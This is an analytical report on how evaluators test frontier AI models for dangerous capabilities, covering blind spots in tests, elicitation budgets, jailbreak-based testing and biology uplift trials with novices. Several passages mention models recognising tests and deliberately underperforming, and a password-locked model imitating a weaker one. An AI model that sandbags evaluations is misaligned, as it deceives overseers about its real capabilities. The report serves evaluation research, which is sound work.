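Suppose that a model is dangerous, and that evaluators give it *n* tests of the same kind. With probability *b*, the tests have a blind spot that hides the capability from all of them. With probability 1 − *b* they have none, and each test then has an independent chance *e* of missing the capability. The chance that all of them miss it is:

P(all n tests miss) = b + (1 − b)eⁿ

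The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of tests grows, but the first term stays the same, so the chance of missing the capability never falls below *b*.

Let *p* again be the prior probability that the model is dangerous. If the tests never flag a safe model, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the model is dangerous after it passes them all:

P(dangerous, given n passes) = p[b + (1 − b)eⁿ] / (p[b + (1 − b)eⁿ] + 1 − p)

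The table uses illustrative values of *p* = 20%, *b* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.3. The last column gives the share of the remaining probability that comes from the blind spot rather than from ordinary misses, which more tests could catch.

| Tests passed | Dangerous, if *b* = 0.1 | Dangerous, if *b* = 0 | Share due to the blind spot, if *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.5% | 7.0% | 27% |
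| 2 | 4.3% | 2.2% | 55% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.06% | 98% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.00015% | nearly 100% |

The first two tests are very useful whether or not a blind spot is possible. By the fifth, the calculations with and without a possible blind spot differ by a factor of about 40. An evaluator who ignored blind spots would consider the question settled, but one who allowed for them could not get below 2.4%.

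The last column separates the two kinds of uncertainty. After one test, most of the remaining probability comes from ordinary misses, which means the evaluators have not studied the model enough, but after five tests almost all of it comes from the uncertainty that remains after study.

Suppose the model has passed five tests, and the evaluators then run one test of a different kind, with its own independent blind spot and the same values of *b* and *e*. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 2.5% to 0.9%, which is lower than any number of extra tests of the original kind could bring it.

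The benefit depends on the two methods having independent blind spots. If there is a 5% chance that a single flaw defeats both methods, for example because the model recognises tests in general and deliberately underperforms, the probability can't fall below 1.2%, however often evaluators use either method.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analysed a similar problem in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. It found that even a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to reach. For tests of whether a number is prime, it concluded that certain published analyses had underestimated the rate of missed errors by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰, about a trillion trillion.

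They also found that unanimous evidence can lower confidence. To see how this could happen with AI models, suppose that each working test wrongly flags 10% of safe models. A long run of passes is then suspicious, because even a safe model would sometimes fail. Suppose also that the flaw makes every model pass, as a bug that marks every answer wrong would. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to 3.7% after four passes, but rises to 5.7% after ten and 10.7% after twenty. Eventually it returns to 20%, because the evaluators become convinced that their tests are broken and so provide no evidence about the model.

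The simple model is weak because evaluators have to guess *b*. When no test raises an alarm, the results look the same whether the AI model is safe or the tests are blind, so passes provide little information about *b*. It is also as hard to measure as any other error rate, because few models are already known to be dangerous. Real flaws can also hide a capability only partly, or hide it from some tests and not others. The 2.4% floor is therefore a reason to look for blind spots, but it is not a measurement.

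### Hard cases

Some of the uncertainty about an untested model would remain after testing. In the table, 2 of the model's 20 percentage points come from a blind spot that the planned tests would not find. Evaluators can sometimes identify such a blind spot in advance. For example, if every available test of a capability uses written questions, they know they will not learn whether a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory. But the tests could resolve the other 18 points, so the blind spot does not excuse a developer for skipping them.

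A model can remain almost unstudied even when the literature on language models is large. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, mostly from 2022 to early 2026. The papers covered medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, not dangerous capabilities. The audit measured how far each paper's models were behind the best model available at the time of testing, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

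The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was widening by about 4 points a year. Its exact size is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the test dates. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a score for the model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Other assumptions about the delay gave medians between 3.83 and 14.84, so the gap appears to be real.

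Many of the papers also left out how the researchers used the model. Among those that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported in the full text whether the mode was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

The audit doesn't show that newer models would have reversed the results. The models in papers with negative findings were no further out of date than those in papers with positive findings, so there is no sign that old models are especially common among claims that AI can't do something. But readers would learn little about a current model from even a thousand papers on its predecessors with their reasoning switched off. If the literature on a dangerous capability looked like this, the right response would be to test the current model properly, not to conclude that the science had reached its limits.

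A heavily tested model can also produce conflicting results, as Mythos 5.1 did when it excelled at the virology questions and did badly on the DNA-screening task. Part of this conflict comes from a lack of study, because a screening task with better marking could remove the doubts about that score. Part would probably remain after further study, because written tests, even if they all agreed, would not show how much a novice could accomplish with the model's help, and no responsible tester will run the experiment that would settle this. Some of the conflict may also come from ambiguity, since specialists can agree about what an answer contains and disagree about how much it helps. Evaluators need to explain where the conflict comes from before they can say what would reduce it.

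A new model whose predecessor was well studied is harder to classify. Evidence about the predecessor is relevant, but a new round of training can add abilities quickly, as OpenAI's hacking scores showed in 2025. Evaluators who use the same tests may still have the same blind spots.

Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that the old model has passed five tests and has a 2.5% chance of being dangerous, and that there is a 10% chance that training has made a safe model dangerous. The new model then starts with about a 12% chance of being dangerous. Five passes on the same kind of test lower that to 3.8%, which is still higher than the old model's figure after the same amount of testing. The tests catch most newly dangerous models, but if they could not detect a capability in the old model, they still cannot detect it in the new one. Developers who retest each generation with familiar tools therefore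 address the lack of study each time, but the uncertainty that remains after study can build up.

### Telling the two apart

A model needs more study if more of the same testing, such as another hundred attempts, would substantially narrow the range of plausible answers. Once the range has stopped narrowing, more attempts won't help, but a modest improvement to the tests might. For example, repeating METR's old tasks would have done little to narrow the very wide range for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas longer tasks could have. That uncertainty still came from a lack of study, since METR knew what kind of task was missing and could pay people to write it.

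A narrow range can also be misleading. NASA's filter, for example, would have produced very consistent ozone readings. The range therefore shows only whether we could learn more by continuing to use the same method.

A result is more informative when independent methods agree on it. A human trial, an agent task and a red-teaming exercise have different weaknesses, so agreement among them makes a shared flaw less likely. However, methods are less independent than their number suggests if they all use the same version of the model, the same prompts or the same threat model, because a single mistake could then affect every result.

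Experts may not judge independently either. Wynne cites 2005 guidance in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change warned its authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can become anchored on earlier ones. A red team that has read the verdict on the previous model is vulnerable to both problems, so it would help to have the specialists record their ratings before they discuss them or see earlier results.

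Disagreement between methods is useful because it shows that at least one of them has a problem or that they measure different things, and evaluators can investigate the cause. When methods with the same hidden flaw agree, evaluators have no reason to look for it.

The third sign is whether evaluators can name an observation that would settle the matter. If they can name one and are able to make it, the uncertainty comes from a lack of study. If making the observation would be unacceptable, such as watching a novice build a biological weapon, the uncertainty is residual unless somebody finds a good substitute. If evaluators can't describe any result that would change their minds, they may be facing ignorance, or their threshold may be too vague. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's standard for novel weapons was unclear in this way.

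A reasonable request to name the missing observation can become a way of dismissing what nobody can yet specify. Wynne describes a public meeting in London in 2001 at which a member of a government biotechnology commission asked the chair of Britain's advisory committee on genetically modified organisms about "unknown unknowns". The chair replied, "Which unknowns?" and declined to add a warning about them to the committee's advice to ministers, because scientists "have to be specific".

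The chair had a point, since nobody can design an experiment to test an unspecified worry, and such a worry applies to every technology. But that doesn't make the probability of a surprise zero. In the simple model, an evaluator can set *b* above zero without knowing what the blind spot is. Wynne suggests that people can also identify conditions that make surprises more likely, such as a rush to sell products based on immature science. That describes the AI industry well, which is a reason to set *b* higher for a new kind of AI system than for a familiar one.

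### The objection that residual uncertainty is only unfinished study

One might object that there is no real distinction between lack of study and the uncertainty that remains after study. A model either can or can't help a novice make a weapon, so some possible observation would settle the question. On this view, "residual uncertainty" remains only because nobody has yet thought of the right tests or paid for them.

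Good evidence supports part of this objection. Within weeks of announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, OpenAI had tested the model further and settled the question. The uncertainty came from a lack of study, though it may have looked like the limit of the available evidence. METR's longer tasks likewise made it possible to measure models that had become too capable for the old tasks. Claims that testing cannot answer a question are therefore likely to be wrong fairly often.

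Residual uncertainty is what remains after study with the methods available when a developer has to make its decision. Better methods may later reduce it, but if one takes two years to develop and the next model arrives in four months, it will come too late for the decision about that model. Whether waiting would be worthwhile is a separate question that depends on the costs and harms of waiting and of going ahead.

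Research does not always reduce uncertainty. *The social amplification of risk framework* cites a US National Research Council report for the point that scientific progress can uncover new uncertainties as well as remove old ones. For example, the discovery that models can recognise tests is important, but it also gives evaluators a reason to trust many earlier results less. This is Runde's objection to Keynes, applied to a whole field.

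Wynne criticizes the promise that scientists will soon have matters under control once they do more research within the same paradigm. The restriction to the same paradigm is important. The satellite team could have collected another decade of filtered data to resolve its doubts about ozone and still missed the hole. An evaluator who responds to every doubt by running the same tests again could similarly keep missing what those tests don't detect.

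It is just as tempting for a developer to make the opposite mistake and present a lack of study as uncertainty that remains after study, because "nobody could know" is a more comfortable explanation than "we didn't check". A developer that claims uncertainty remains after study should therefore be able to list the methods it has used, give the results of each, and explain why the feasible tests it has not run would be unlikely to change the answer. If it can't, it should assume that the model needs more study.

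## Capabilities that testers fail to bring out

A developer can run every planned test and still miss a capability because the model had a confusing prompt, lacked a tool or ran out of time. A score therefore reflects both the model and its set-up. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim that omits the set-up is a claim about only one testing configuration. The AI Security Institute (AISI) treats elicitation, the process of bringing out a model's capabilities, as a research subject in its own right. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which better elicitation improved models as much as training them with five to twenty times the computing power.

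### What changes a score

Prompts are the easiest thing to change. For example, testers can ask the model to plan before it acts or to split a task into parts. The effect of wording alone is hard to measure because testers usually change the tools and scaffolding at the same time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of work on hacking tasks, in which the institute rewrote a model's instructions, improved its command-line tool and reorganised its scaffolding for longer tasks. The success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The new set-up also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that the old one needed.

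The effect of the computing budget is better measured. Testers usually cap the budget in tokens, and a run that reaches the cap counts as a failure even if the model was making progress. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual, along with software that summarised earlier work when a run grew too long for the model to read at once. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any run succeeded. The table shows the average gains for six models, in percentage points.

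| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Raised to | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from ten runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
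| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

Individual models differ widely from the averages, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large.

The usual token budgets for hacking tests have been much too small for recent models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that models solved about another 8% of the institute's tasks when it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) finds that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress over the past year also looks about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of the extra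 tokens.

The number of attempts within a run also matters. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers, scores rose by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points without it. Even without feedback, a run earned credit if any of its answers was right, although a user might not have known which one to trust.

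Testers can also train the model further. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability. A few examples are unlikely to teach a difficult skill from nothing, so the models probably still had the ability. This training doesn't always work, so a failure to restore an ability is useful evidence, but not proof, that the model lacks it.

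### How AISI runs an elicitation experiment

AISI's protocol is a checklist. Researchers first measure the model's baseline score with a standard set-up and decide how they will analyse the results. They run a pilot study before the full experiment. They also improve the set-up on one set of tasks and measure the final score on a separate set.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, draws on this protocol. It suggests that testers explore two to five tasks by hand, adjust the set-up on 70–80% of the tasks, and take the reported score from the remaining 20–30%, which they have not looked at. Tuning the prompts on the tasks used for the reported score could overstate what the model can do elsewhere. The guide calls this one of the most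 common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Researchers then look for serious failures and fix them. They read transcripts, particularly of failed runs, to see whether the model misunderstood the instructions, put its answer in the wrong format or subtly refused. They make sure it can use its tools, and they keep trying prompting techniques that might help. The International Network recommends starting with small runs and recording each change, the reason for it and its effect. The record should include how much reasoning the model was allowed and whether its safeguards were on. Testers should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a faulty installation can make a model perform worse than it should. At the end, AISI's researchers report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed attempts.

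Transcripts are important because a pass rate doesn't show why a model failed. AISI's 2025 article *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that a pass rate doesn't show how much the model would improve with more engineering work. METR (2024) proposed that evaluators do some basic elicitation and then sort the remaining failures by whether further work would easily fix them. METR based this proposal on practical experience and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

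### Helpful-only models

Developers use helpful-only versions of their models to avoid refusals. However, Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, as had the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.

Testers may have missed some of Mythos 5.1's capabilities for several reasons. The model learned from web text and the output of other models, both of which can contain refusals, so it may still refuse some requests even without the later refusal training. Testers also used an earlier snapshot, which may have been less capable in other ways. A model may also hold back deliberately.

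Both of the testers' measurements are therefore imperfect, since the finished model may refuse and the helpful-only model differs slightly from it. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses its red teams had found, including a lack of original ideas, were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version. It saw similar weaknesses in the finished model and kept its verdict on novel weapons, but with modestly lower confidence.

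Testers could estimate the difference in ability between the helpful-only and finished versions of a model by giving both the same harmless biology tasks, which neither has a reason to refuse. They can also test the finished model with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat its safeguards. AISI found that its best jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. If a jailbroken model did much better than the helpful-only one, testers would know that the helpful-only score was too low.

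### The dispute over the RNA task

One of Anthropic's automated tests for novel weapons is a harmless design task that it ran with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an unidentified laboratory measurement. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones to score highly. The sequences are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology.

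The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. In each of its eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 had a graphics processor, two hours for running tools and one million tokens. Anthropic set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. The model passed the first on both prediction and design, and beat the 90th percentile on prediction. One of its eight attempts also beat the best human score on prediction.

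Outside reviewers objected that the comparison favoured the people, who they estimated had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They priced a million tokens at $50 and suitable researchers' time at about $150 to $250 an hour. On those prices alone, two to three hours of work would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, so the estimate seems cautious. Cost is only one way to compare them, though, and the model and the people had about the same amount of clock time.

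Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the budget was low. AISI found that an agent typically uses millions of tokens on software engineering and hacking tasks that take a person an hour. The same may not hold for RNA design, but a cap of one million looks low for a task of two to three hours. Anthropic also ran a second version with two million tokens, 24 hours of tool time and the graded reports of eight earlier attempts by another model. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so its original scores were below the best it could do. Because Anthropic changed three things at once, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the larger budget.

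The model's budget in a test should depend on what the attackers in the threat model could spend. A well-funded group would spend more than $50, or more than the price of three hours of a scientist's time. Human scores help show how hard the task is. Giving the model and the humans equal resources would make the comparison between them fairer, but it would not show what the model can do for an attacker.

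The dispute probably did not affect the verdict. The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to meet CB-2, and Anthropic had based that conclusion mainly on expert red teaming. Anthropic regards success on the RNA task as necessary for designing new biological sequences but far from sufficient. If a later model did badly on the task, however, Anthropic could not take much reassurance from that result without knowing how the model would have done with a larger budget.

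### When a plateau supports a negative verdict

The reviewers asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with the computing budget, or to justify the budget it had chosen. Plotting the score against the budget can reveal differences between two models that get the same score at a single budget. In the invented example below, both models solve 20% of the tasks with one million tokens.

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
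|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% |
| 2 million | 26% | 26% |
| 4 million | 32% | 29% |
| 8 million | 38% | 30% |
| 16 million | 44% | 30.2% |

If the threshold for concern were 40%, a test that stopped at eight million tokens would clear both models, but Model A would cross the threshold at the next doubling. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the largest budget with:

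growth = [score(cap) − score(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Model A gains about 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and Model B gains about 0.7. Growth below 1 point is classed as weak, so only Model B has reached a plateau.

Testers would still need to find out why B's score stopped rising. If its runs ended at a time limit, extra tokens could not have helped. On the RNA task, for instance, testers would have to extend the two hours of tool time along with the token cap. A plateau is stronger evidence of a model's limit when the model has no new approaches left to try. McFadyen and colleagues studied runs without feedback. On FrontierMath, 94% of these runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer, while on TerminalBench about a third used up their tokens.

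Testers should also try dividing the token budget between several runs. The HealthBench scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, but splitting the full budget into ten separate runs raised the share of tasks with an above-median answer from 50% to 78%. A tester who saw only the first result would have underestimated what a user could get by running the model several times.

If B's score is well below the threshold and stays flat under these checks, up to a budget larger than the attackers in the threat model would have, a negative verdict is reasonable for those attackers and the methods known at the time.

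Models' success rates often keep rising as testers allow them more tokens. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens could reach the wrong verdict.

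Long runs are not always expensive. With the 50-million-token cap, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. For the RNA task, eight attempts at each of the five budgets in the table would use 248 million tokens and cost about $12,400 at the reviewers' price. Cost can become an obstacle when testers need many tasks and budgets of billions of tokens. AISI is therefore trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and to define a "minimum informative budget" at which a model has stopped solving new tasks.

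Testers sometimes have good reasons to set a low token cap. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for tracking time horizons, because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their horizons. It acknowledges that scores under this cap understate what the models can do. These scores are useful for comparing models but not for ruling out a capability.

### What more effort can fix

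More effort from testers can fix failures caused by the set-up, such as a missing tool, a badly worded instruction or an early cut-off, but it is less likely to help when the model lacks the necessary knowledge or judgement. Anthropic found that better prompting and scaffolding partly corrected the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 in biology, but gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". The model tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. These persistent failures are better evidence of a real limit than one low score would be, although an untried method might still have worked.

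Testers cannot try methods that people invent after a model's release. On SWE-bench, an older set of software-engineering tasks, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. AISI found that new models with basic scaffolding historically failed to match the previous generation with the best outside scaffolding, so better scaffolding could improve performance at least as much as a new model does. The advantage had narrowed by AISI's latest tests, but it is unclear whether scaffolding had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy.

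Larger budgets can also change the results for models already in use. When AISI and the security company Irregular raised their limits and added software for summarising long runs, models from before November 2025 also improved, though by less than newer ones. A developer that had tested one of those older models under an ordinary cap would have recorded too low a score. Token prices are also falling. The reviewers' figure for Mythos 5.1's generation was $50 per million tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $40 per million output tokens for its successor.

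A company that runs a model on its own computers can retest it when a better testing method appears, and tighten the safeguards if necessary. It can't tighten the safeguards on copies of a model whose weights it has published. An open release therefore needs a larger safety margin for later improvements, or much stronger evidence that the model is far from the threshold.

### The advantages testers have over misusers

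Thorough elicitation can also overstate the practical threat. Most misusers lack the testers' access and expertise, and have to get past the public version's safeguards. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to find a working jailbreak for biology in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. A misuser may also fail to get good answers from a model that can give them. Anthropic found that getting the most scientific help from its models was difficult and error-prone even for very experienced researchers.

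The highest score that experts can get from a model is not a reasonable measure of the help an average criminal would receive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of matching its elicitation to the resources of the actors in each threat model. The review supports this policy but recommends describing those resources in more detail. Without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether the developer tested for a student with a laptop or a well-funded team.

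This objection is strongest for skills that attackers would have to supply themselves, and weaker for anything they can buy or copy. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% and required no special technical skill from the operator. Once somebody publishes a good scaffold, a novice can use it too. Testers also face the same difficulty that Anthropic's experts had with its models, so they may have missed abilities that a more skilful or luckier user would find.

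Developers can deal with both problems by measuring two scores. The full-effort score estimates what a capable group could do with few restrictions, including after the weights are stolen. The second score, measured with the access, skills and budget of a particular kind of attacker, estimates the more immediate threat. If only the full-effort score is above the threshold, the developer is relying on attackers' lack of skill or access, and needs separate evidence that attackers will continue to lack them.

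## What biology trials with people add to test scores

Researchers can measure how much a model helps novices by giving it to them and recording what they achieve. A handful of biology trials have done this, mostly with tasks on a computer and occasionally in a laboratory. In the largest laboratory trial, AI models helped novices much less than experts had expected. How reassuring this result is depends on how large an effect the trial could have detected and on why the models didn't help more.

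### How researchers measure uplift

To measure uplift, most researchers give one group the model and the internet, and a control group only the internet. They can report uplift as the difference in success rates, *p₁* − *p₀*, or as the risk ratio, *p₁*/*p₀*, where *p₁* is the success rate with the model and *p₀* is the rate without it. "Risk" here means the probability of any outcome, including success. A rise from 1% to 3% gives a ratio of 3 but adds only two percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of only 1.2 but adds ten points. The number of extra people who succeed depends on the difference, so a ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates.

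In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. That score doesn't measure how much the model would help a novice. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer, and carry out a good one by hand.

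Long procedures also have many points of failure. Suppose a novice gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time and has only one try. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a model raises the rate to 90% at every step, the chance more than triples, to 35%. If it helps with only five steps, the chance rises to 19%. If novices manage one step only 5% of the time, and it needs a skill the model can't teach, the overall chance can't exceed 5%, however good the advice on the other steps is. The same model could therefore produce a large uplift or almost none, depending on where novices get stuck.

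### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the 153-person trial that CSIS cites. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could work four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory.

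The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the companies' safety filters. These included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 at the start, and GPT-5 from August. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The team blocked AI tools for the control group. It also blocked email, messaging and forum posting for both groups, so that nobody could ask another person for help. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

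The tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials and as separate exercises. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

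Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The table also lists results for each task, including a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid and a later task in measuring RNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the same success rates, rounded.

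| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

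The clearest benefit was in growing cells. The AI group's success rate was 14 percentage points higher, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without it succeeded, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This second comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and the team ran several such tests without correcting for how many it ran.

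Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. It estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance, but it uses much more of the data than a comparison of four people with five.

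People with AI also got further before they failed. When the team split four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people attempted successive steps, and anyone who reached a late step also counted at all the earlier ones. A model of each person's furthest step, which accounts for this, estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. A determined person with more than eight weeks might turn such partial progress into success.

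### What the trial could have detected

Before the trial, the team assumed from pilot work that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size as statistically significant. This chance, called statistical power, was much lower in practice because so few people completed the tasks.

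With *n* people in each group, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, using a one-sided 5% test, is approximately:

p₁ − p₀ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n)

The first number is the cut-off for the 5% test, and the second is the extra margin needed for 80% power. With *p₀* at 6.6% and 76 people per group, *p₁* comes to about 20%. AI would therefore have had to roughly triple the completion rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues similarly calculated that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an increase to about 17%, but only a 36% chance of detecting an increase to about 12%.

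Five people in the control group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 successes for a significant result under the team's test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 250 people per group. For a 1.5-fold increase, they would need about 860 per group.

The trial therefore doesn't rule out uplift, even though it found no significant difference. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. A developer that cited this trial to show that mid-2025 models gave novices no help would give false reassurance.

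The trial provides good evidence against a large absolute gain. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, well below the 21.6 points that the team had assumed. But the trial did not rule out a doubling, because the ratio of the assumed rates, 2.15, is inside the interval for the ratio. Much of the surprise was that novices in both groups did so badly.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had far less statistical power. Researchers asked employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to get bacteria to make a small protein, and compared those with an AI reasoning model to those with only the internet. Hong and colleagues list the pilot among studies with ten participants or fewer. The results suggested some benefit from AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. With five people in each group,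 for example, the AI group would need at least four more successes than the control group to reach significance. The pilot was more useful for showing how novices used the model, the equipment and each other's help, and how to run such a study.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Researchers from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere got a very different result when the work was done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), they gave novices eight sets of biosecurity tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

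The study had 57 participants. Ten had no scientific or technical background and did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI so that each could serve as their own comparison. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience and did the two sets of coding tasks, usually one task each, either with or without AI. Expert scores were available for four of the task sets. The experts had worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices with AI outscored them on three of the four sets.

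Accuracy was low even with AI, despite the ratio of 4.16. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got about five out of six answers wrong. (Those rounded rates give a ratio of 3.4, within the study's interval.) The critique adds that the task closest to actual misuse produced the noisiest results. Most of the written results depend on the same ten people, a few of whom found some of the questions online. All participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

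Despite these caveats, even the lower end of the interval is a large gain. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models helped novices answer difficult biology questions, but much weaker evidence that they would have helped the same people produce anything.

### Why the two results differ

Both studies gave novices o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, among others, so newer models can't explain the larger uplift on computer-based tasks.

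Low power explains why Hong and colleagues couldn't distinguish a modest benefit from none, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the studies. Their pooled interval for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, and the interval for computer-based tasks starts at 2.63. The comparison is rough, because the two ratios measure different kinds of success. A ratio also can't be large when most people succeed without help. Since 55% of the control group grew cells, AI could have raised that rate by a factor of at most 1.8. But the success rate for assembling DNA could have risen fivefold, and the interval for that task ended at 1.7.

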